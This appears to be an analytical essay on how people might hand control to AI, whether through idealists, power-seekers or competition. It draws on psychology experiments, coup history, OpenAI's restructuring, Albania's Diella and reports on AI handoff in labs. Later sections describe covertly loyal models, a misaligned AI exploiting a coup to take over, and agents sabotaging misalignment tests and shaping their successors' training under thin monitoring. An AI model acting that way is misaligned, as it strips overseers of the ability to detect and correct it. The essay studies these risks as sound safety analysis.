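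Buterin argues against Alexander using one of Alexander's older essays, which distinguished asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, which work equally well for anyone. Logical argument is asymmetric because, done properly, it can only prove true things, while violence is symmetric because a bad man's punch hurts as much as a good man's. Buterin considers Plan C the opposite of an asymmetric weapon, because a company can justify racing by its good intentions whether or not it deserves to win. He also suspects that in most conflicts both sides have good reason to think they are right. To the losing side, an opponent who imposes his idea of justice then looks much like a selfish one.

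Alexander replied that he favours bargaining too, but that a failed bargain doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers a different comparison. In it, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward those citizens or arrest them too.

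Unlike Ukraine's army defending Ukraine, a company that builds a superintelligence it can't control threatens the whole world, whatever its reasons. Alexander's comparisons therefore hold only if the careful company would be much safer, and if its lead gave it time to become so. CA23, a pseudonymous critic, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to do this (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026).

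A company also has options between stopping forever and racing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals don't follow. It would lose some of its lead, but not all of it. Irving concedes that companies find it hard to act on ambiguous evidence, such as evidence about whether a rival has really slowed down. His proposal still answers much of Alexander's complaint, since it includes a plan in case the race continues. It does less to address Buterin's worry, because the company would still decide for itself whether it was careful enough to resume.

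### Giving people what we would want

A person who sincerely wants to help others has to decide what would be good for them, and may use her own ideals as a guide. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested this in a laboratory. Some participants, called choice architects, decided which options other participants would have. Each option paid one amount that day and another half a year later, and taking more money at once meant getting less in total. For example, the choice architect might see these three:

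- Nothing now and 15 euros later.
- 2 euros now and 9 later.
- 4 euros now and 2 later.

The choice architects could remove up to two of the three options. They could also keep all three and write a message or mark an option as inadvisable. Removing an option therefore meant that they didn't trust even an informed person to choose well. In this example, 15% removed the middle option and 31% removed the most impatient one.

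The choice architects mostly believed they were helping, and the researchers ruled out that they simply enjoyed control. They also paid some attention to the people they restricted, and imposed much more patience on those who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content. But when the researchers delayed all the payments, so that nobody could have money that day, the choice architects imposed slightly more patience than before. This suggests they weren't just protecting people from the temptation of immediate cash.

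Patient people imposed more patience on others, treating their own preferences as a standard for everyone. They also wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did, a common error called the false consensus effect. As a result, strict choice architects expected their rules to restrict about as many people as lenient architects expected theirs to. Similarly, lighter drinkers were more willing to raise alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

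Most participants left even the worst option in place, and the sums were small, so the experiment doesn't show that people are generally eager to control each other, but it is more informative about those who are. An engineer who admires efficiency and long life might give a governing AI those priorities and honestly expect most people to share them. The same error could lead supporters of a handover to overestimate how many people agree with them, particularly if they live in San Francisco, where the idea is much more popular than elsewhere.

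Of these mechanisms, projection depends most on benevolence, because an indifferent person has no reason to remove a stranger's options. But projection also requires confidence that one's own ideals suit other people. A benevolent person without that confidence could advise others and let them choose.

### Certainty about the right outcome

People usually accept a decision they dislike more readily if they think the procedure was fair. The psychologist Linda Skitka has found that fair procedure helps much less when they see the issue as one of right and wrong. In early experiments, participants read about a murder trial. If they believed the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair whether or not the investigation had been proper. If they believed he was guilty, they thought his death was equally fair whether a court ordered it after a trial or a vigilante killed him.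 Proper procedure mattered to participants only when his guilt was unclear.

Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008) review this research in *Morality and justice* and conclude that whether people with strong moral convictions accept an outcome depends more on its moral rightness than on the fairness of the procedure. Its moral rightness also affects whether they later see the authority that produced it as legitimate. In an experiment by Mullen and Nadler (2008), people who read about a trial whose verdict went against their moral convictions were angrier than other participants, less willing to accept the verdict, and more likely to leave with a borrowed pen. This shows a change in behaviour as well as opinion, but taking a pen is weak evidence of how people would act on constitutional matters.

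Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler re-examined some of the evidence for this finding and disputed it, arguing that procedure still mattered to people with strong moral convictions. In reply, Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their method of analysis but conceded that people's views of a procedure before the outcome sometimes predict their views of it afterwards, even when they have a moral stake in the result. The safest conclusion is that moral conviction often weakens concern for procedure but doesn't always remove it.

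Someone who believes an AI could prevent millions of deaths may see a referendum or parliamentary inquiry on handing it control as a dangerous delay that kills people. The experiments support this only indirectly, because participants mostly judged other people's decisions, while someone considering a handover would be deciding whether to skip the vote.

Moral conviction could also prevent a handover. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, report that people experience moral convictions as objectively true, and that authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on these convictions. Someone who believes it is wrong for machines to rule might therefore reject a handover even after losing a fair referendum on it.

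Moral conviction is a form of confidence, and it isn't necessarily benevolent. The participants who approved of the vigilante wanted justice for a murder, and there is no reason to think they wanted to help anyone.

### Interest and sincere belief

Self-interest can affect what an honest person believes. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published an experiment based on a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. Pairs of participants, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver, read the same evidence and tried to agree on a settlement. Before bargaining, each privately predicted what a real judge would award and earned a bonus if the prediction was accurate.

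The motorcyclists' predictions were about $18,500 higher on average than the drivers'. Bluffing can't explain the gap, because the predictions were private and a biased one could lose someone the bonus. Among pairs who read the evidence before learning which side they were on, the gap was only about $7,000, and 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of the other pairs. People seem to have read the evidence in their own side's favor when they already knew which side they were on.

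This makes the sincerity of AI's leaders harder to interpret. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues convincingly that their warnings aren't a marketing trick, because many of these leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

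But unlike those early warnings, the belief that a particular company should be at the front doesn't predate the companies. Zarkesh describes a gradual change at Anthropic, which first questioned whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually became comfortable with AI that helps to build its successors. Each step suited the company's commercial interests but could also have been a reasonable response to faster rivals, so the sequence alone doesn't establish bias. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which is evidence against bias if the sacrifices were large.

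People can have interests other than money at stake. A researcher who has spent fifteen years on AI has a personal reason to believe that the work was worthwhile, and someone with no shares in any company may still want to have helped build the AI that ended disease. The mechanism doesn't require benevolence, as the bargaining experiment shows, but a benevolent person may find it harder to notice in herself, because she can check her motives, find that she does care about others, and stop looking.

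### "It will happen anyway"

People who believe nobody can prevent a handover can also help bring it about, even if they don't want it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with safety. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". People who think a pause is undesirable have a reason to want the work to continue, but even people who regret the work may do it anyway if they think a pause is infeasible.

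An engineer in this position might reason that if she resigned, the company would replace her within a month, and she may well be right. Five hundred of her colleagues could reason the same way, and each could be right about their own resignation, even though the project would stop if they all left. Their mistake is to treat a decision they could make together as one that each must make alone.

Silence makes the outcome look more certain than it is. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how small differences between people can decide whether a crowd acts. Suppose that all 100 employees of a company oppose a handover. One would say so unprompted, another only after one colleague had, the next only after two had, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up speaking. But if the employee who needed one colleague to speak first needs two instead, only one employee ever speaks, and an outsider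 would conclude that nearly everyone accepted the handover. This could partly explain the "silent consensus" that Dean Ball describes in the AI industry.

People can believe an outcome is inevitable without having benevolent motives. They only need to be confident in a forecast, and scientists have sometimes proved such forecasts wrong. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. Any laboratory could have carried on and published first. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They had far less money at stake than AI companies do, and they had to wait months rather than decades.

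## Are idealists a likelier route than power-seekers or competition?

Confident, well-meaning people could produce a bad handover, but so could ambitious ones, and so could ordinary competition between companies that would all rather keep people in charge. The strong form of the benevolent-motives thesis ranks idealists ahead of both rivals. The three explanations make different predictions:

| | Idealists | Power-seekers | Competition |
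|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the final say | AI, on purpose | A person or small group, acting through AI | AI in practice, while people keep a formal right to overrule it |
| How it happens | An open decision | A secret plan or sudden seizure | Thousands of small decisions |
| What someone with a comfortable lead would do | Hand over anyway | Secure their own rule | Slow down |
| What would prevent it | Persuading them, or everyone else refusing | Soldiers, staff or machines that disobey | An agreement that binds rivals |

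The best test would be to see what someone does with a comfortable lead. But *AI 2040* predicts that the winner of the race won't have much of a lead, so this test may never happen. The available evidence, from theory, laboratory experiments and politics, is weaker.

### Seizing power with AI

Would-be dictators have always needed help. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over in August 1991, a special forces unit refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They are mainly concerned with three dangers:

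- A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and a government might later use that model throughout its armed forces. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else.

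In each of these cases a person keeps the final say, so none is a handover to AI. Someone who wants power has good reason to rule through AI but little reason to cede power to it. This seems to support the benevolent-motives thesis, because it leaves idealists as the main people who would deliberately give up control.

A dictator might still lose control by accident. A comment under the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who stages such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use humans to keep it in check. If the AI is misaligned, the plotter has made it very easy for the AI to take over. Something similar happened with human soldiers in medieval Egypt, where the sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a corps of slave soldiers, the Mamluks, because he trusted them more than free men. They killed his son and heir within months of his own death in 1249, and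 went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years.

The comment also points out that if the AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed him the power, this would be evidence that alignment was working, though it would do little to reassure everyone else. Even a loyal AI could leave its master with less control than he thought. The city council kept its veto but forgot how to write a budget, and a ruler who has dismissed his ministers and generals may likewise be able to overrule the AI but not to govern without it.

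An ambitious ruler might also deliberately hand control to an AI to bind his successors. He would lose nothing if the handover took effect only after his death. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco boasted that he was leaving everything "tied up and well tied", but Spain held free elections within two years of his death in 1975. An AI with the final say and instructions to preserve the regime could have kept his arrangements in place.

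Power-seekers can lead to control by AI, but usually in two steps. Most people first lose control to a person, who may later lose it to AI. Whether the second step happens depends mostly on how well the AI is aligned with that person.

### Keeping up

Competition could lead people to lose control to AI without any idealists or dictators. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people vote, choose what to buy, and are useful. Workers receive about 60% of American national income and spend it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and staff, which has given even selfish rulers a reason to educate people and sometimes to extend their rights. If AI did the work, people could still vote, but a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less need to please voters.

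Companies would replace people with AI even without idealists, because AI can work without rest and a company can copy it for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few such obligations for AI. Students and employers who expect a job to disappear will spend less on training for it, so people will get worse at the job and be replaced sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect that managers who resist replacing people will eventually lose out to managers who don't.

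This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten equally large companies share a market. Nine require people to approve every important decision, and they grow by 5% a year. The tenth lets AI decide and grows by 30%. After ten years, the tenth company has about 48% of the market. If it grew by only 10% a year, it would have about 15%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a company gains by taking people out of its decisions, and nobody yet knows how large that gain will be across a whole economy.

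The OpenAI employee roon makes a version of the same argument, remarking that organisations give more of themselves to the machines whatever their aims. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

If competition is the cause, though, people probably won't lose control through a formal handover. A company gains speed when managers stop checking the AI's decisions, and it saves money when it dismisses the people who could take over from the AI. It gains much less by formally giving up the right to switch the AI off, because keeping an unused right barely slows the company down or adds to its expenses. Competition would therefore tend to leave people with formal authority they can't use effectively, as if the council kept its veto but lost its finance department.

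### How strong is the competition argument?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, among others, assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That is a large assumption, because building AI requires chip factories, power stations, investors and political permission, and millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time. They might elect a government that stopped the process halfway. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion before that happened. This is plausible, but the outcome would then depend on whether the companies' influence grew faster than the voters' anger.

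Ownership is another weak point. Shareholders who never visit a factory still receive its profits and can help replace its managers, and this might change little if the managers were AIs. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a milder outcome in which people stay rich through shares or public payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. Shareholders would have some protection for as long as governments enforced property rights, while people without shares would depend on everyone else's generosity.

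Aligned AI might also help people resist. If every voter had an assistant that was on their side, it could warn them about what they were losing and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues deny that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would be enough. That seems right for assistants that serve the companies that made them, but it may be too pessimistic for assistants that serve their users. Even if all voters understood the problem, though, they would still have to agree on what to give up, and so would rival countries.

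These criticisms make it less certain that competition would leave people with no control at all. They are less of a problem for the narrower claim that competition pushes organisations to delegate more than they otherwise would. Idealists face the same pressure, which is one reason careful companies race.

### People who won't let go

People who have authority often keep it even when they would earn more by giving it up. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. In each round, a "principal" and an "agent" saw 36 cards, 35 of them face down. One hidden card was the principal's favourite and paid her 40 points, and another was the agent's favourite and paid him 40. The other hidden cards paid nothing, and the face-up card paid each player 10. Both players could pay for a chance of seeing every card, and a better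 chance cost more. Whoever held the right to decide then picked one card for both of them. The principal started with this right and could give it to the agent before either searched.

In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card paid the principal 35 points, only five fewer than her own favourite. Letting the agent decide gave the agent more reason to search, so the principal could spend less on searching herself. Principals gave up the decision 35.5% of the time in one version and 42.7% in the other, although a principal who cared only about money would have done so every time. Those who gave it up earned on average 30.4% more in the first version and 44.5% more in the second than those who kept it.

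Part of that gap was hard to foresee. If everyone had played perfectly, giving up control would have raised a principal's earnings by only about 3% in one version and 10% in the other. Keeping control cost more than that partly because principals who kept it spent too much on searching. But given their own guesses about how hard the agents would work, most principals would have expected to do better by delegating. Even with practice, principals often kept control. In a version with 50 rounds and a bigger reward for delegating, they gave it up in 56.5% of the last 25 rounds, when the prediction was again 100%. Many seem to have disliked being overruled, since principals were less likely to delegate in the round after an agent overruled them.

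This is evidence against any theory in which powerful people give up control because someone tells them they would be better off. It fits the power-seeking explanation well. It also makes competition look more important, because people who are reluctant to give up control may do so only when rivals force them to.

But many idealists would not be giving up much of their own authority. An engineer who helps an AI take over a country's government loses one vote, while ministers and judges lose their jobs and every other citizen loses a vote too. The experiment measured how reluctant people were to give away their own decisions, and they may be much more willing to give away other people's. The agents also had their own favourite card, whereas supporters of a handover imagine an AI that wants only what people want. Principals might have trusted such an agent more, or they might still have hated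 being overruled.

The experiment also somewhat supports Mill's fear of a passive people. Depending on the version, 30 to 50% of the players without the right to decide made no effort, even though a little effort would almost always have left them better off.

### Officers who promise elections

Soldiers who overthrow a government usually say they are acting for the public good, so coups are a useful test of declared motives. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Nancy Bermeo (2016) calls a coup "promissory" if its leaders present it as a defence of democracy and promise to hold elections soon. Such coups made up 35% of successful coups in democracies before 1990 and 85% afterwards. In the article's supplement, Bermeo classifies each coup by the formal statement its leaders made after taking power, and counts Turkey's 1971 and 1980 coups as promissory.

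Bermeo followed up twelve promissory coups from 1990 to 2012. In Haiti, the promised elections never came, and foreign intervention restored the elected president. After the other eleven, the new rulers held elections, but the wait ranged from five months in Honduras to more than six years in several countries. The coup leaders or their favourites won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable. Political and civil rights later improved substantially only in Lesotho, though it was too early to judge Fiji, which had voted in 2014.

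Eleven of the twelve kept their promise if it was to hold an election of some kind, but only one did if it was to create a better democracy. Someone who promised that AI would govern only until people were ready to take over again could keep that promise in the same narrow way, by holding a vote after twenty years in which the AI had supplied most of what voters knew.

The rise from 35% to 85% shows why a declaration of good intentions is weak evidence of sincerity. Army officers probably didn't become much more democratic around 1990. But after the Cold War, Western governments were more willing to cut off aid to military rulers, so coup leaders had more to gain by promising elections. Suppose that in both periods one in five coup leaders was sincere, and that sincere leaders always promised elections. Before 1990, 20 of every 100 coup leaders would have promised sincerely and 15 insincerely,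 so 57% of promises would have been sincere. After 1990, 20 would still have promised sincerely but 65 insincerely, so only 24% of promises would have been sincere, little more than the 20% of all coup leaders who were.

Investors, recruits, regulators and customers like to hear that an AI company exists to benefit humanity, so AI companies have a reason to say so whatever their leaders believe. The leaders may also believe it and be wrong about their own motives, as the bargaining experiment with the Texas lawsuit suggests. Executives' promises to keep humans in charge are weak evidence of what they intend, for the same reason.

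An insincere promise can still be useful if somebody enforces it. Waldner and Lust (2018) note in *Unwelcome Change* that recent military coups are likely to lead to elections within five years, which was less common during the Cold War. Officers who never meant to hold elections may have had to hold them anyway.

### Who inherits the machinery?

Idealists, power-seekers and competitors might also act one after another. Hayek described such a sequence in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), a warning to socialists whose good intentions he mostly accepted. He argued that a central plan needs a single ranking of everyone's needs, and since free people don't agree on one, the planners must have the power to impose it. Idealists would create that power but be badly suited to using it, because the work would involve coercing people and lying to them. People with few scruples would do this more willingly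 and rise faster. A leader would also need a large and united following, which is easiest to build from people who accept ready-made opinions and share an enemy.

Economic planning has turned out less badly than Hayek feared. Britain nationalised its coal mines, railways and much of its steel industry after 1945, and voters removed the government responsible in 1951. Hayek later said he had described a tendency, not a certainty. Tanzania fits his account somewhat better, because ambitious officials shaped much of Nyerere's programme, although Nyerere stayed in charge.

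OpenAI is a convenient test of the argument because a lawsuit has made many of its internal documents public. According to a January 2026 court order published by FindLaw, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders created it partly to prevent Google and its subsidiary DeepMind from controlling the most powerful AI alone.

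Within two years the founders had concluded that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money for the computers they needed. They discussed forming a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to control. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that the proposed structure could let Musk become a dictator if he chose, which was the kind of outcome OpenAI existed to prevent. They also questioned why Altman was so keen to be chief executive. Musk left the board in early 2018.

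The structure then changed several times. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and left the nonprofit board in control. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with a largely new board. The company later planned to end the nonprofit's control, but in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reports that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders, and that Musk's lawyers called this a "cosmetic restructuring". OpenAI completed the change that October and removed the cap on returns. The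 nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's board.

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued, accusing Altman and others of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. Some of the documents suggest that people inside OpenAI saw the conflict at the time. According to TBPN Digest's *Elon vs. OpenAI* (2026), Brockman wrote that converting to a for-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes another internal note that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". Private notes are better evidence of motive than press releases because their writers have less reason to try to look good. These notes show that their writer had moral doubts about a plan while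 he was considering it, but not that he never meant the original promise.

After a trial in the spring of 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), which put the company's value at $852 billion.

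Hayek's prediction fits this history only in part. He expected the idealists to lose their places to worse people, but Altman and Brockman, two of the founders, were still running the company a decade later. Sutskever left in 2024, along with many of the staff who cared most about safety, so some sorting did take place, though people leave companies for many reasons. The biggest change was in the organisation's need for money. Each new structure gave investors more, and the founders usually said they couldn't pursue the mission without the investment. That may well have been true, since a laboratory that couldn't pay for computers would have had little influence.

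The 2023 episode is more troubling for anyone who relies on good founding documents. The nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make the dismissal last because, in a competitive industry, the staff and investors could take the company's value elsewhere. In 2025, however, outside officials helped preserve the nonprofit's control. So OpenAI is best described as a mixed case. Idealism helped start the project, competition reshaped it, and the founders suspected each other of seeking power throughout. None of this was a handover to AI, and one company can't confirm a general theory.

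### Three verdicts

We can be fairly confident of the modest claim that sincere idealists could bring about a handover. Well-meaning planners have overridden millions of people before, and some people close to the most capable AI systems sincerely favour a handover. The main doubt is whether such idealists would ever have enough authority. The principals in the card game were reluctant, which suggests that the people above the idealists would resist, at least until competition or a crisis meant they would lose a lot by resisting.

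Whether idealists are the likeliest route depends on what counts as ceding control. If it means only deliberately transferring the final say, idealists are probably a likelier cause than power-seekers, who would nearly always rather keep it. This deserves moderate confidence at most, because it rests on an argument about incentives rather than any observed case, and Franco's boast shows that rulers sometimes care what happens after they die. If ceding control includes any loss of control to AI, competition looks likelier than idealism. Competition affects everyone whatever they believe, needs no plan, and has already changed the structure of a company whose founders set out to resist it. Confidence in that ranking should be low to moderate, because nobody knows how much organisations will gain by leaving people out, or whether voters would accept it.

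Idealism may still contribute to a loss of control that competition drives. A company that feels forced to let AI make its decisions will do so more readily if its staff believe that AI decides better, and a government will more readily give up its right of recall if people see that right as an obstacle to saving lives. Competition can lead a company to replace its finance staff with AI, but it may take someone who believes in AI's judgment to propose abolishing the human veto. If so, the full transfer needed both causes, and it makes little sense to ask which was the main one. Practical control would have been lost even without the belief, but the final, formal step would not have been taken.

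The claim that safeguards against bad actors would miss idealists is partly right, and Bermeo provides the best evidence for it. As coups became rarer, elected leaders increasingly weakened the checks on their own power by legal means. In Ecuador, 82% of voters supported President Rafael Correa's plan for an assembly to rewrite the constitution in 2007, and 64% approved the result a year later. The assembly pushed aside the sitting Congress, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. A rule that cuts off aid after a military coup doesn't apply to these changes. Whether or not Correa was an idealist, an idealist who wanted to hand control to AI would probably also act openly and with a popular mandate.

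Safeguards against AI-enabled coups would have mixed success against idealists for the same reason. A search for secret loyalties would not flag a model whose makers had openly told it to govern for everyone's benefit. But a rule that no small group may direct the most capable systems alone would restrain a well-meaning group as much as a malicious one. It is fairly clear that some safeguards would miss most idealists, but much less clear how many idealists would get past the safeguards as a whole.

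## Which warning signs can be observed, and which are visible now?

People who wanted to hand control to AI for everyone's benefit would have little reason to hide it, so much of the evidence would be in laws, contracts, budgets and speeches. It is harder to tell the early stages of a handover from ordinary automation. A city that is handing its government over to AI and a city that has bought good traffic-light software may both employ fewer people and overrule their systems less often each year.

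In a well-meant handover, people lose the practical ability to take a decision back from AI, and somebody believes they are better off without that ability. Observers need evidence of both the loss and the belief, because competition can cause the loss even when nobody thinks it is beneficial, and many people who hold the belief haven't given up any control.

### Losing the ability to take decisions back

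The easiest signs to measure are how often people overrule the AI and how much work it takes them to do so. In a housing office, an officer might be able to accept the AI's choice of tenant with one click but have to write two pages to reject it. An office that only wanted to save time would have no reason to require the two pages, so the requirement suggests that somebody there sees disagreement with the AI as a danger to tenants.

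A fall in overrides can mean that officers have stopped checking the AI's recommendations, but it can also mean that the AI has improved. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and officers notice half of its mistakes, so they overrule it five times per 100 cases. That rate could fall to one in 200 because the AI is now wrong only once in 100 cases and officers still notice half of its mistakes, or because the AI is no better and officers who have stopped reading now notice only one mistake in 20. The office could find out which by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations, counting how many the officers catch, and withdrawing any they miss before anyone is affected.

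The power to dismiss the AI is a more specific sign. An observer can look up who holds it, what vote it requires, and when anyone last tried to use it. Competition gives people little reason to abolish this power, so someone who proposes abolishing it probably thinks that voters or officials would use it badly. But people can sensibly give up one veto if they keep another. For example, pilots must follow collision warnings, but governments can still change that rule.

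Observers can also compare the decisions an AI makes with the document that first authorised it. Some expansion is ordinary, since a company that automates its invoices will probably automate its payroll next. Expansion is more worrying when the only argument for giving an AI a new job is its success at the last one, especially if the new job involves choosing goals. It is not a warning sign if each extension was supported by separate evidence and approved in a separate vote.

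People may also lose the skills they would need to take a task back. A drill would measure this better than staff numbers, because two experienced people may be able to do what twenty beginners can't. Once a year, the city's finance department could write a budget without AI, and the council could see how long it took and how bad the result was. Competition also erodes skills, so a failed drill is weak evidence about motives. It points to a well-meant handover if the city could easily afford to keep the skills but decided that people were better off without the burden.

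The loss of a skill is a warning sign when people need that skill to judge the AI's work or replace the AI. Not every lost skill matters. For example, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, don't count it as disempowerment when people can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

### Believing that the loss is good

People who believe a handover would save millions of lives may well think their critics are wicked, since strong moral conviction can weaken concern for fair procedure. A company that automates to save money has no need to think this. Observers should look at what happens to objectors more than at what people call them, because critics are sometimes ignorant and political arguments are often rude. They could record whether an organisation answers objections, whether objectors keep their jobs, and whether it treats a refusal as information. Julius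 Nyerere did not when he took farmers' refusal to move as a sign that they needed more pressure.

Secrecy is harder to interpret because companies routinely hide plans from rivals and governments have good reason to hide instructions for making weapons, so the reason given for it matters most. If officials withhold a plan because they think the public would panic or choose wrongly, they have already decided that the public shouldn't have the final say. It also helps to check whether someone independent is allowed to see the plan and tell the public that it exists.

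The claim that a handover is inevitable is the weakest of these signs, because it may be an honest forecast and people who dread a handover make it as often as people who want one. An observer can test the claim by asking what evidence would change the speaker's mind and how much the speaker's organisation spends on alternatives. The claim becomes a sign of a well-meant handover when people use it to avoid asking for consent, for example by arguing that a vote would only delay the benefits.

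### Albania's AI minister

The best-known test case in government is Diella, a chatbot that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the rank of minister in September 2025. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Albania's national information-society agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Its task was to fight corruption in public procurement, through which governments buy things such as roads and hospital equipment. Unlike the officials in charge of contracts, who can take bribes or favour relatives, a chatbot has no family to favour.

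Rama has continued to describe the project as a public service. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that his government had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Diella's legal position is more modest than its rank suggests. The presidential decree that accompanied its appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and the government gave no details at the time of how people would oversee it. It remains unclear which of its decisions, if any, officials have to accept. Rama answers for Diella and can presumably have it altered or switched off, so Albania has not irreversibly handed over control. If Diella did choose who won contracts, power would have moved from the ministries towards the prime minister and the agency that maintains the software. Hasanaliaj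 (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions, and in this case it is probably still a small number of people.

That matters because investigators are examining an alleged scheme to rig the agency's tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported on the first anniversary of the appointment. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the investigation also covers alleged co-operation with a criminal group. The allegations are unproven, and those reported concern the agency, not Diella's own work. They still expose a gap in the anti-corruption argument, because the people who write software's instructions can take bribes even though the software can't.

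Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a cover for a plan to embezzle money. If that is true, Diella is not a well-meant handover. Outsiders can't easily tell, because an honest government and a corrupt one would both promise contracts free of corruption.

The clearest warning sign in Albania is the growth in Diella's scope. It began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people obtain documents from a government website, and within eight months it was a minister. Its work helping people obtain documents is not evidence that it can judge bids for a motorway. The government still appears able to take back the role, and a future government could probably abolish the post in a day.

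### Handoff inside AI companies

AI companies provide much better figures. On 23 November 2026, Apollo Research published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, which covers the use of AI to develop more AI. Its earlier *Apollo Update May 2026* defined "AI handoff" as the process by which humans hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems. This term is broader than "handover" because it includes power that people could still take back.

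Apollo describes companies giving AI agents a growing share of the work in AI research, the review of that work and the decisions about it. It thinks this handoff has now reached decision-making, and that this is a critical point. The companies can't guarantee that the agents are aligned, and a misaligned agent could influence how its successors are trained and sabotage the tests meant to detect misalignment. Each generation could then pass its misalignment to the next, which Apollo calls a "misalignment cycle". The cycle would also weaken the power of recall, since staff who relied on sabotaged tests would see no reason to use it.

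According to Apollo, people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity inside these companies, and automated monitors handle most of the rest. The companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed that companies report how much AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), sets out the results:

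| Measure at Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| Research and development led by AI, February 2026 | Under 1% |
| Research and development led by AI, August 2026 | About 26% |
| Work in which AI at least collaborated, August 2026 | Over 90% |
| Work that AI did with no human involvement | None of the work measured |
| Agent decisions that a live monitor blocked, August 2026 | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts that a later check flagged each week | About 100,000 |
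| Flagged transcripts that reached a person each week | About 50 |

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the 26% as work that AI completed with only high-level supervision. It adds that, according to OpenAI, the company's systems routinely finish research tasks that would take employees days.

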